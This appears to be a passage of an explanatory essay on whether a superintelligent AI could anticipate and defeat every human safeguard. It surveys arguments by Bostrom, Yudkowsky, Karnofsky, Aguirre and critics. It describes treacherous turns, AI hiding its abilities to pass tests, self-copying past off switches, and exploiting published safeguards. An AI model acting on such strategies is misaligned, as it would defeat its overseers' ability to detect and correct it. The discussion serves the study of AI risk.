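# Could superintelligent AI defeat every human safeguard?

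## What the prediction says and what it assumes

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning, science and persuasion. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the early 1950s about whether people could keep such a machine under control. One view is that they could not, because an AI far more capable than people would foresee and get past every protection they set up, including those that depend on a person noticing something wrong and speaking up.

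No single text defines the prediction, and most people who come close to making it claim something narrower. One of the bluntest statements is only about physical protections. In Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, Turing's nephew, Sir John, argued that an AI able to communicate with other computers would immediately spread itself around the world. He said "there is no possibility of sticking it in a Faraday cage" (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) or of pulling the plug after that. But he then urged people to think about how to control such an AI, so even he did not treat the matter as closed.

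### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the prediction is that every safeguard would fail against a superintelligence. The weak version is that some might work, but people could not rely on any of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to both in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He wrote that if an AI already has a "decisive strategic advantage", "any attempt to stop it will fail". This resembles the strong version, but it is nearly true by definition, because Bostrom's term means an advantage large enough for complete world domination. The dispute is over whether an AI could gain that advantage despite safeguards meant to prevent it. Bostrom also wrote that it would be "hubristic" to suppose that people could anticipate every strategic consideration that might influence an advanced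 AI. This supports only the weak version, because a safeguard might still stop a move that nobody foresaw.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten safeguards, each with a 90 percent chance of failing, independently of the rest. Nobody could rely on any one of them, so the weak version is true. But the chance that all ten fail is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, so the strong version is probably false. This calculation assumes independence. A common cause of failure, meaning one fact or event that makes several safeguards fail together, could raise the 35 percent towards 90. The obvious candidate is a large capability gap between an AI and the people and tools that check it.

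The weak version of the prediction may be enough for someone deciding whether to build such a system. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he worries about AI for which "total civilizational defeat is a real possibility". He claimed that defeat is possible and then pointed to the stakes, which is much easier to defend than a claim that defeat is certain.

### The terms, and four kinds of safeguard

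Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much they require. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), requires an AI to surpass humans substantially "in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, requires only that a system can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks, except those where humans are already close to the best possible performance. His example of an exception is noughts and crosses, where two competent players always draw, however intelligent they are. Much of the argument is about whether getting past a given safeguard is more like noughts and crosses or more like chess, where extra intelligence still helps.

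An autonomous AI system pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "AI agent" for a similar system, one that plans, adapts and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check what an AI does and correct it. Autonomy and oversight are in tension. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) says that people become less able in practice to monitor, understand and correct an agent as it gains capability and broader access to tools. One of the definitions of "loss of control" gathered in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

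An AI is misaligned when its aims conflict with what its developers or users intend. Misalignment is the usual reason for expecting an AI to work against safeguards, but it isn't the only one. Nielsen pointed out that an entirely obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage on behalf of a doomsday cult. Obeying the cult would give it a reason to defeat other people's safeguards.

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent, detect, stop or limit harm from an AI. Technical safeguards are built into software, like a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out a poison recipe. Physical safeguards are part of the hardware or the building, like a breaker that cuts power to a server room. Legal safeguards work through rules and penalties, such as a fine for selling a product without the required tests. Human safeguards are people doing their jobs, such as an engineer who sees something alarming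 in a test log and tells a regulator. An insider who reports danger this way is a whistleblower.

These kinds of safeguard overlap. Any safeguard that works only if a person notices, decides or acts is a human-involved safeguard, and that includes many of the technical, physical and legal ones. For example, a breaker needs someone to throw it, and a fine needs an inspector to discover the violation. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists several broader measures. Review boards would vet risky research projects, though a board can misjudge a project or never hear of a secret one. Confinement would restrict what an AI can affect, for example by only allowing it to answer questions. The paper also lists using AIs to hold other AIs in check, which matters for the capability gap because the overseers would no longer be unaided humans.

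### Where the idea came from

The off switch has been part of the debate from the start. In *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC Third Programme talk broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) imagined a machine that thinks more intelligently than people do. He supposed that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He argued that people ought to feel humbled even if the switch worked, not that it would fail. He was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a radio discussion programme from about the same time, where he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

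Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that people could fail to stop a machine in time even if its off switch worked. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, treated human control as feedback, in which a person sees what the machine is doing and then acts. He compared losing that feedback to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the body sends back no information about its position. Similarly, people facing a machine that works faster than they can follow "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He concluded that where nobody can intervene in time, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. His argument requires only speed on a narrow task, not superintelligence, and the draughts programs of his day could already beat the people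 who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

The idea of runaway improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design even better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, he wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. People who quote Good often omit that condition, as an article in Gizmodo noted. They also often omit the opening sentence of his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It asserts that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which makes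 Good hard to present as a pessimist.

Bostrom's book combined these ideas and added an argument about concealment. An AI with hostile aims would have reason to behave well while it was weak, pass its tests, and turn on people only once they could no longer resist. He called this the treacherous turn. The book compares humans to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, but says humans have one advantage in that they make the first move.

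### Five premises

Stripped of its history, the prediction needs five things to be true.

1. The AI is far more capable than the people, and the tools, that check it.
2. Its aims conflict with the safeguards.
3. It can learn or infer what the safeguards are.
4. It can find a counter to each of them.
5. It can act before people respond.

If the AI is not much more capable than the people guarding against it, it is an ordinary opponent of the kind that locks, audits and passwords stop every day. If its aims don't conflict with theirs, it has no particular reason to attack the safeguards. It also cannot plan around a safeguard it cannot find out about. Even if it knows everything about a safeguard, it may have no way to defeat it, just as no player, however capable, can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses. And a counter that takes a week to carry out fails if people need only a day to notice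 and cut the power.

In each of these cases the conclusion no longer follows, but it could still be true, because the AI might defeat the safeguards another way. The conclusion depends least on premise 3, about knowledge of the safeguards. An AI that copied itself widely for some unrelated reason would have defeated the off switch without knowing it existed.

Barrett and Baum had already given the larger catastrophe argument a similar shape. They drew it as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how conditions combine to cause a failure. Six conditions must hold together:

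- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- somebody builds the AI that starts the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it.

Removing any one of these conditions blocks the catastrophe. The tree treats containment failure as one condition, and premises 3, 4 and 5 are an attempt to specify what that failure would consist of. None of the five premises deals separately with deterrence. It fits best under conflicting aims, because if an AI is persuaded that it would lose more than it gained by attacking a safeguard, its aims don't, for practical purposes, conflict with that safeguard. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the tree because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain.

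Critics dispute different premises, so they can seem to talk past one another. Some dispute premise 1 because they doubt that superintelligence is possible or near. Others accept premise 1 as a forecast and try to make safeguards work before it comes true.

Premise 2, about conflicting aims, rests on two of Bostrom's theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that AIs with very different final goals would have the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller and Cannon object that the theses together rely on two incompatible notions of intelligence, one that includes moral understanding and one that leaves it out.

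Premise 4, that the AI would have a counter to every safeguard, is challenged on the most varied grounds. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote *My response to AI 2027* (2025) about a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence kills most or all of humanity. He set aside whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. Abram Demski, in a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, summarized Buterin as granting the story up to its last steps and then disputing the tools the AI would win with: biotechnology, hacking and persuasion. Evidence from contests between unequal opponents also bears on premise 4, and mathematical limits on what any program can predict bear on premises 3 and 4. Arguments about early warnings, and about what a whistleblower could report in time, concern premise 5.

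The strong and weak versions differ over the word "each" in premise 4. The strong version requires a counter to every safeguard people could devise, so a single exception refutes it. The weak version allows exceptions, as long as people cannot identify them beforehand.

### What today's systems can show

As of December 2026, AI is superhuman in some fields and works for long stretches unaided, but no system is generally superintelligent. MIRI expected AI to pass through a stage something like this on the way to superintelligence, with "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates a significant chance that companies will eventually hand parts of AI research to a misaligned agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have shown more advanced planning and more ability to undermine oversight since January 2025.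 Experts still disagree greatly about how likely a loss of control is.

None of this tests the prediction directly. Nielsen complained that people answer claims about superintelligence by listing what current language models can't do, which he compared to refuting a claim about rockets by discussing bicycles. His complaint applies equally to people who take a misbehaving chatbot as proof that a distant successor would beat every defence. Bostrom gave another reason to be cautious, this time about good behaviour. He suggested that among weak systems, the smarter ones may well be safer, and that a long record of this would reassure everyone until greater intelligence began to make systems less safe.

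*Extinction Risks from AI*, *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) in full citation, offers a more exact test of what counts as evidence.

Suppose Alice has built a rocket, aimed it at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob replies that it will miss because the Moon moves. A model of the flight can be crude in many ways and still help us judge Bob's argument, but a model with a stationary Moon is useless for this, however precise the rest is. Similarly, an experiment on present AI can inform premise 4 only if there is a real capability gap between the AI and whoever is checking it. Most everyday experience with chatbots involves no such gap.

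Some premises are therefore easier to test against present evidence than others. Conflict with safeguards is the easiest to observe, and it can occur before superintelligence exists. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that agents have already tried to break into government and company websites. Those attempts are much weaker evidence about whether an AI could counter every safeguard, partly because any attempts that went undetected are missing from the record.

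Relying too heavily on this indirectness creates a problem. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014), considered the natural objection that developers could test an AI thoroughly in a closed environment before releasing it. Bostrom's reply is that a hostile AI would pass the tests. Danaher found this conceivable but troubling, since it seems to imply that no amount of evidence could ever rule out a treacherous turn, and even that a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. He supposed that Bostrom, if pressed, would accept that a large body of reassuring evidence makes a treacherous turn much less likely, but he could not find that qualification in Bostrom's chapter.

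## The case that every safeguard would be anticipated and defeated

The people who hold this position most firmly disagree about how deep the problem goes. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks lasting control is impossible in principle. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he wrote that people "can't permanently control" agents more intelligent than themselves, and that a superintelligence would not be rebelling, because it is "uncontrollable to begin with". One of his reasons is that nobody can show that a non-deterministic system, one that may respond differently to the same input, is always 100 percent safe. Nobody can show that a deterministic system is superintelligent in practice either, he argued, because such designs can't cope with unfamiliar problems. But no bridge or vaccine meets that standard of safety, so this reason supports only the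 weak version of the prediction, that people could not rely on their safeguards. His claim that people can't "permanently" control such agents is also consistent with a safeguard that holds for thirty years and then fails.

MIRI is more pessimistic about the outcome but less certain that it is inevitable. Its research leadership put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon, and MIRI wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence, "everyone dies". But it expects that an AI without the defects that worry it could in principle be built. It thinks nobody is close to finding out how, and it sees no workaround for a superintelligence that is already misaligned.

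The physicist Anthony Aguirre falls somewhere in between. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and had already argued against building superintelligence at all in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In *Control Inversion* (2025), he tried to show why people could not control it. For him, "meaningful human control" requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He called such control over a superintelligence "essentially unattainable", but conceded that a technical path might exist. It would use formally verified systems, which are programs mathematically proven to behave in certain ways, and developers would have to expand the systems' abilities very gradually. Aguirre thinks this would require reversing nearly all of the field's current priorities.

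So even these writers don't quite claim that every conceivable safeguard would fail. The best case for that claim combines their arguments with one from Karnofsky and one from a philosophy journal.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People who doubt the prediction often ask how an AI would get past, for example, an operator whose hand is already on the breaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, think that nobody should expect to be able to answer. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compared the problem to playing Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They could not predict its moves, because that would require them to play as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it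 would win. In the same way, they argued, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will succeed. Nielsen made a similar point about sceptics who want a detailed scenario, arguing that people should expect to fail to anticipate an AI that really is superintelligent.

This can sound like a trick, since the result of a chess game follows entirely from the moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, shows why it isn't one. (The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He once tried a story about a mind greater than a human one, and his editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it.)

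Suppose an amateur is playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and the amateur, who has no idea which it will play, reasonably gives each a probability of 5 percent. Suppose the amateur also plays an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using the amateur's probabilities. On any single turn, the amateur gives the same probabilities to both opponents' moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

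The difference shows up when an opponent makes a surprising move. If RandomBlue plays a move that looked bad, it probably was bad. Deep Blue plays a move $z$ only if it rates $z$ above every alternative:

$$EU(z) > EU(y) \quad \text{for every other legal move } y,$$

where $EU$ is its estimate of its chance of winning after that move. If Deep Blue plays a move that looked bad, it has probably seen something that the amateur missed, and the amateur should become more pessimistic. The knowledge that Deep Blue chooses well is extra information, and no list of probabilities for its next move contains it.

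A security team that has blocked every attack it can think of is in the amateur's position. How reassured should it be? Let $q$ be the chance that the team would find a flaw in a safeguard if there were one. When the team searches and finds nothing, the odds that the safeguard is sound go up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

If $q$, the chance that a search would find an existing flaw, is 0.9, a team that was 50 percent confident in a safeguard should be 91 percent confident after finding nothing. If $q$ is 0.05, it should be only 51 percent confident. A failed search is excellent evidence against flaws that people can find, but almost no evidence against flaws that only a superintelligence would find. People sometimes argue that failing to imagine a break is no evidence at all, which is a slight exaggeration.

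This argument supports premise 4, that the AI could find a counter to each safeguard, without anyone having to name a counter. It takes premises 1 and 2 for granted, because the AI has to be much the stronger player and has to be playing against the safeguards. The reasoning may also fail, as Arbital allows, in a very simple and closed domain such as noughts and crosses. The chess comparison also assumes equal starting positions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that a grandmaster should beat even the program AlphaZero if AlphaZero starts without its queen, and people guarding an AI would start with nearly all of the pieces.

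Another problem with using chess to support the strong version is that Stockfish can win without capturing every piece. At checkmate, the loser may still have a rook that was never attacked. Similarly, people could lose even if an alarm worked as designed, because the AI never had to do anything that would set it off. This makes the AI's task easier than premise 4 suggests.

### One gap is enough

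An attacker needs only one open route to a disaster, so defenders have to block every route. MIRI thinks this makes real life much harder than chess for the weaker side. Attacks could come from anywhere in the physical world, and people could anticipate "a hundred different novel attack vectors" and still miss most of the possibilities. A superintelligence could also prepare several approaches at once, and "only one of them needs to work".

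The size of this advantage depends on how people arrange their safeguards. Suppose there are $m$ routes to a disaster with $k$ safeguards on each, that each safeguard fails with probability $p$ independently of the others, and that the AI tries every route. The chance that it gets through somewhere is

$$1 - (1 - p^k)^m.$$

Suppose an AI can try 100 routes, and each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. With one safeguard on each route, the AI is practically certain to get through. With two, the chance is 63 percent, with three about 10 percent, and with four about 1 percent. So having to cover every gap isn't hopeless in itself, because a few independent safeguards on each route can make up for the number of routes.

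MIRI's argument concerns routes that aren't on the list. If nobody has thought of a route, it has no safeguards, so $p^k$ for that route is 1, however well people have protected the other hundred. On those other routes, a single cause that makes several layers fail together could do nearly as much damage.

People may also leave gaps without any help from the AI. Aguirre argued that competition between developers and economic pressure to delegate decisions to AI systematically undermine strong control measures. A company that checks every important action by hand will be slower than a rival that doesn't. MIRI raised a related problem for safeguards that involve people. If someone inside a cautious project recognises that its AI is dangerous, the project may halt, but that won't stop a less cautious one. And the more the economy depends on AI, the more it costs to switch the dangerous systems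 off.

This argument needs less than premise 4, because the AI only has to defeat the safeguards along one route. But it assumes that failed attempts put the AI at little risk. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of alerting people who could then shut the AI down, the chance of making 100 attempts unnoticed would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. MIRI's answer, which is much like Bostrom's treacherous turn, is that a superintelligence would make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could strike decisively. That may be right, but it also depends on premise 3, because the AI would have to know which actions people can detect.

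### Numbers and speed

Karnofsky's argument in *AI could defeat all of us combined* does without superintelligence altogether. He imagined that around 2036 someone builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that a person can do remotely from a computer. Developing such a system takes vastly more computing power than running it. Using a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed $10^{30}$ operations to train the system and $10^{14}$ operations per second to run one copy. The computing power needed for training could therefore run the finished system for

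$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds},$$

which is about 300 million years. Put differently, the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. If each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would still be 30 million. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and do research on running more copies with the hardware they had.

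This version of the argument relies on the number of AIs, where others rely on superior intelligence. No single copy is far more capable than the people checking it, so premise 1 is false of each AI alone, but it may be true of all of them together. Karnofsky accepted that people could unplug the servers and that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he doubted that it would stop a population of this size.

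He was unusually open about his assumptions. He asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and put off the question of why they would. This assumes premise 2 outright, and it also assumes coordination, on which much of the argument depends. A reader who commented on MIRI's essay on the forum LessWrong expected hundreds of different AI designs, organised into competing firms. Such firms might serve human interests better than the AIs inside them would, much as a butcher serves customers to earn a living. Another commenter replied that most of the AIs could be copies of a few models. Two copies with the same final goal have no reason to put their own interests first, so they would find it easier to cooperate than people do.

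It isn't clear who is right about this. Karnofsky's scenario seems more worrying the fewer models there are. But if people can rely on even a minority of the copies, his calculation works partly in their favour, because those copies could help guard the rest.

Speed is a separate advantage. MIRI noted that modern transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It suggested picturing a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never stop working and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. At that speed, the nation would do about 190 years of thinking in each week of our time.

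AIs that did two centuries of thinking wouldn't necessarily make two centuries of progress, although MIRI says at one point in its essay that they would. Elsewhere in the essay, MIRI points out that a car that is 100 times faster won't make grocery shopping 100 times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the shop. Suppose a project takes human researchers ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. Thinking ten thousand times faster would shrink the nine years to about eight hours, but the year of waiting would remain, so the project would finish only about ten times sooner. MIRI replied that a fast thinker would redesign the work to wait less. Google's programmers test several designs a day, while the designers of space probes plan carefully, run simulations and make do with few tests. Every test would seem slow to a mind that fast, so on MIRI's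 account it would work the way the probe designers do.

To show how speed affects the people in charge, Aguirre imagined a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. One week for the executive is nearly a year for everyone else. By the time the executive has read a report and replied, even loyal staff have long since had to decide without an answer. Aguirre argued that people's control of a superintelligence would be either impossible or meaningless even if they aligned it perfectly, because of the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought.

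Unusually, that argument doesn't need premise 2. It supports premise 5, that the AI can act before people respond. It is also narrower than the prediction, because people's loss of control isn't the same as a catastrophe if the AI really has the aims they want it to have, though some people would think the loss bad enough. The comparison also assumes that the company can act at full speed without waiting for the executive's signature, but a bank can make even a very fast company wait by refusing to release money until a particular person has signed.

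### Only one try

Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail, finding out why and trying again. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues against relying on this method for AI because "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, distinguishes the period Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, from the period After, when it could do so if it preferred to. People can run as many tests as they like Before, but the methods they test have to work After, in a situation the AI has never been in. Suppose a country considering Bob for dictator first tries him out as the mock dictator of a small town. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Karnofsky called this the "King Lear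 problem" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, after the king who has to decide how much power to give each of his daughters before he abdicates.

Testers might try to convince an AI that it has a real opportunity to take over when it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that this would test only AIs dumb enough to fall for it. They replied similarly to the proposal that several superintelligences could police one another, saying that the arrangement itself would have to work the first time.

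Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of this argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. His best example is the failure of a safeguard on NASA's Viking 1 lander, which worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Its engineers knew that nobody could go there to repair it, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The engineers had foreseen mistakes and prepared a way to correct them, but this mistake destroyed it. An off switch or a reporting channel is vulnerable in the same way if the system it is meant to correct can also affect it.

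A second probe illustrates the limits of testing. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded. Nobody had reproduced those conditions on Earth. NASA understood the relevant physics very well, and Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their systems far less.

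Critics have mostly disputed the inference that having only one critical try means having no useful practice. In a passage that readers quoted in the discussion of MIRI's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but argued that people can learn from experiments and failures before it. Another critic in that discussion said that a difference between the tests and the real situation matters only if it would make the safeguard fail, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia despite the differences between the two places.

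A defender of the argument answered with an example that used invented numbers, in which two dozen things change between the safe situation and the dangerous one. Careful people notice earlier signs of twelve of them and imagine another six in advance, which still leaves six surprises. Yudkowsky accepts that NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, and that the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without that knowledge. So both sides think that some lessons carry over from weaker AIs to stronger ones, but they disagree about whether enough of them do. Examples from spaceflight can't settle that disagreement. Yudkowsky says that most space probes succeed, because their designers start from ideas that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and he thinks that nobody has such an idea for superintelligence.

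The single-try argument shows that nobody could know beforehand that safeguards would work, or fix them afterwards. It doesn't show that they would fail, though it is often presented that way. The argument strongly supports the weak version. For the strong version, it mostly adds to premise 5, because it means that a late response is as useless as none. It depends on the first serious failure being irreversible. If some failures of a very capable AI were serious but survivable, people would get more than one try. Yudkowsky responds that being able to imagine a mild failure doesn't rule out a fatal one. That is true, but how much people could learn in time depends greatly on how likely each is.

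Yudkowsky and Soares also used the argument to explain why human judgement might not help. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they imagined aliens who offer humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists then discover Newton's laws, which pass a thousand tests. The laws are wrong near the speed of light, but the only warnings are small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have to refuse the whole project because of anomalies like these. Anyone who reported an odd result from an AI test could face the same difficulty, because that result might be the only evidence of a problem, against a large amount of reassuring evidence.

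### Studying the safeguards in advance

Developers and researchers publish a lot of what they know about controlling AI. In *Counter-productivity and suspicion* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Jakob Stenseke asked whether they should. The paper is about how to control an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals conflict with human interests. AGI usually means AI that is at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks.

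Stenseke's argument from counter-productivity is that people who work on controlling AGI describe their methods openly, so a misaligned AGI could learn about those methods and use that knowledge to counter them. The work would then have helped the AI it was meant to control, which is a reason to keep it secret. His argument from suspicion is that open discussion of how to control an AGI may make humanity look threatening to it, and so make it more likely to treat people as a threat. He concluded that both arguments support a policy of silence for people who worry about the problem. He thinks they probably also apply, though less directly, to research on giving AIs the right goals.

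He offered these as *pro tanto* reasons, which carry some weight but can be outweighed. He rejected the objections he considered to the two arguments. After considering objections to the policy itself, he reached no conclusion on whether people should adopt it. He ended with advice on what people can safely discuss whether or not they adopt it.

The counter-productivity argument supports premise 3, that the AI can learn what the safeguards are. The suspicion argument bears on premise 2, because it describes how a conflict might arise or get worse. Neither supports premise 4, because an AI could know all about a safeguard and still be unable to counter it. Publishing a safeguard helps an AI most when the safeguard depends on surprise, as an unannounced inspection does, and least when it depends on a physical limit.

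The argument also partly conflicts with the one about chess. Keeping safeguards secret would gain little against a superintelligence that could work them out for itself. So if secrecy would make a real difference, the AI's ability to anticipate people has limits, and the strong version looks less certain. Secrecy therefore seems most useful against an AI of middling ability, which could exploit a published weakness but not discover it alone.

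Secrecy also has drawbacks. If developers hide how a safeguard works, fewer outsiders can find its flaws and report them. Some safeguards that involve people can't work in secret at all. For example, employees have to know that a reporting channel exists before they can use it, and an AI that can read the company's documents will probably know about it too.

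## The case that defences can hold against a more intelligent opponent

Several critics of the prediction accept, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI could be far more intelligent than people, but they doubt premise 4, that it would have a counter to every safeguard. Some think intelligence alone doesn't give an AI the means to act. Others expect the defenders to have powerful AI too, or think clever long-range plans rarely work in a messy world. Several weak safeguards together can also be much stronger than any one of them, if they don't all fail for the same reason.

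### Intelligence and power

Intelligence is roughly the ability to work out what to do, and power is the ability to make it happen, but the two are easy to confuse. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded the point and added that, by that definition, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence means getting what you want, a superintelligence wins by definition, and we learn nothing about whether a machine that is brilliant at science would win.

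In Patel's view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and physicists don't run the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. But Patel also thinks that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire, which makes the example less reassuring. A reader replied, much as Karnofsky had argued, that thousands of copies of an AI could act together and so have the advantages of a clever society. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, so people watching for a scheming AI might see only a successful company.

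Another reply is that intelligence can be used to acquire power. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, argues that an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination gains the leverage to take over important resources and institutions. This is plausible, but it leaves open how long that would take and whether people could interrupt it.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had made the same distinction using animals in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said Stephen Hawking couldn't get an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. A new AI would be in a similar position, because it would be on a server and have to talk people into doing things for it. Einstein could have tried to force the cat in, but his intelligence wouldn't have helped much. Cegłowski's third example was the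 Australian army's attempt to massacre emus with truck-mounted machine guns in the 1930s. The emus scattered, and the army gave up.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered that people are much easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and will work for money. An AI with an internet connection could trade shares, phone people, rent computers and pay someone to put a cat in a carrier. Cegłowski's picture of an AI stuck on a server is also out of date, now that AI agents work online by themselves. But any ordinary customer can hire a stranger. The reply shows that an AI could do a great deal without a body. It doesn't show whether the AI could defeat people who were trying to stop it.

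MIRI responded to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. They have also developed genetically modified mosquitoes that have only sons, which could eventually drive a mosquito species extinct. The same would apply to an AI only if it survived its early defeats, as humans did. If people caught an AI attacking a safeguard and shut it down, that AI would get no second encounter, though a later AI might. Unlike rats, people can also use the time between encounters to study what went wrong.

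Cegłowski also argued that intelligence belongs to a civilisation more than to a single mind. If you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, he said, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. MIRI replied that a single rack of servers could hold many minds as capable as Einstein's, which would start with everything humanity knows and share each new skill instantly. But even with that many colleagues, the designers would still lack a factory, which is their main problem on the island.

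### Positions that nobody could win from

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues mainly that a bad enough starting position can defeat a superintelligence. He doubts that superintelligence is a coherent idea, but he imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than a person at everything people do. Even a weak chess player can beat it if it has only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, Hoel expects that the best humans would win consistently with a 30-second head start. The AI may think a hundred times faster than they do, but the game runs at the same speed for both sides.

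Hoel compared conquering the world to a game of StarCraft in which the AI starts with a single drone and humanity's bases already cover the map. He said no player could reliably win from that position, whatever their strategy.

One of his readers thought that the claim depended heavily on the word "consistently". An AI that usually loses might still win once, and that would matter a great deal if many AIs tried. The same reader doubted that an AI would try to conquer the world, since staying alive is less risky and much easier. This objection is to premise 2, about conflicting aims, and it fails if the AI thinks people are likely to switch it off.

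A second reader made the more serious objection that people might give the AI a better starting position. They could hand over one decision after another because the AI makes better ones, until they were as helpless without it as people today would be without electricity. Hoel's argument is strong for an AI that escapes confinement with no resources, but much weaker for one that already runs factories and advises governments. His argument also implies that people can protect themselves by limiting what they hand over, even if they can't limit how clever the AI is.

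A poor starting position also matters less if the weaker side grows quickly. Suppose an AI controls a thousandth of the resources that its opponents control, and doubles them every six months, while its opponents take ten years to double theirs. After $t$ years the AI has doubled its resources $2t$ times and its opponents have doubled theirs $t/10$ times, so it catches up when

$$2t - \frac{t}{10} = \log_2 1000, \quad \text{or} \quad t \approx 5.2 \text{ years}.$$

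If it starts with a millionth instead of a thousandth, it needs about 10.5 years, which is only twice as long. These growth rates are invented, and five years is a long time for people to watch a rival grow without doing anything. But the calculation shows why an AI that people trust is much more worrying than one they are already fighting.

### Slow institutions

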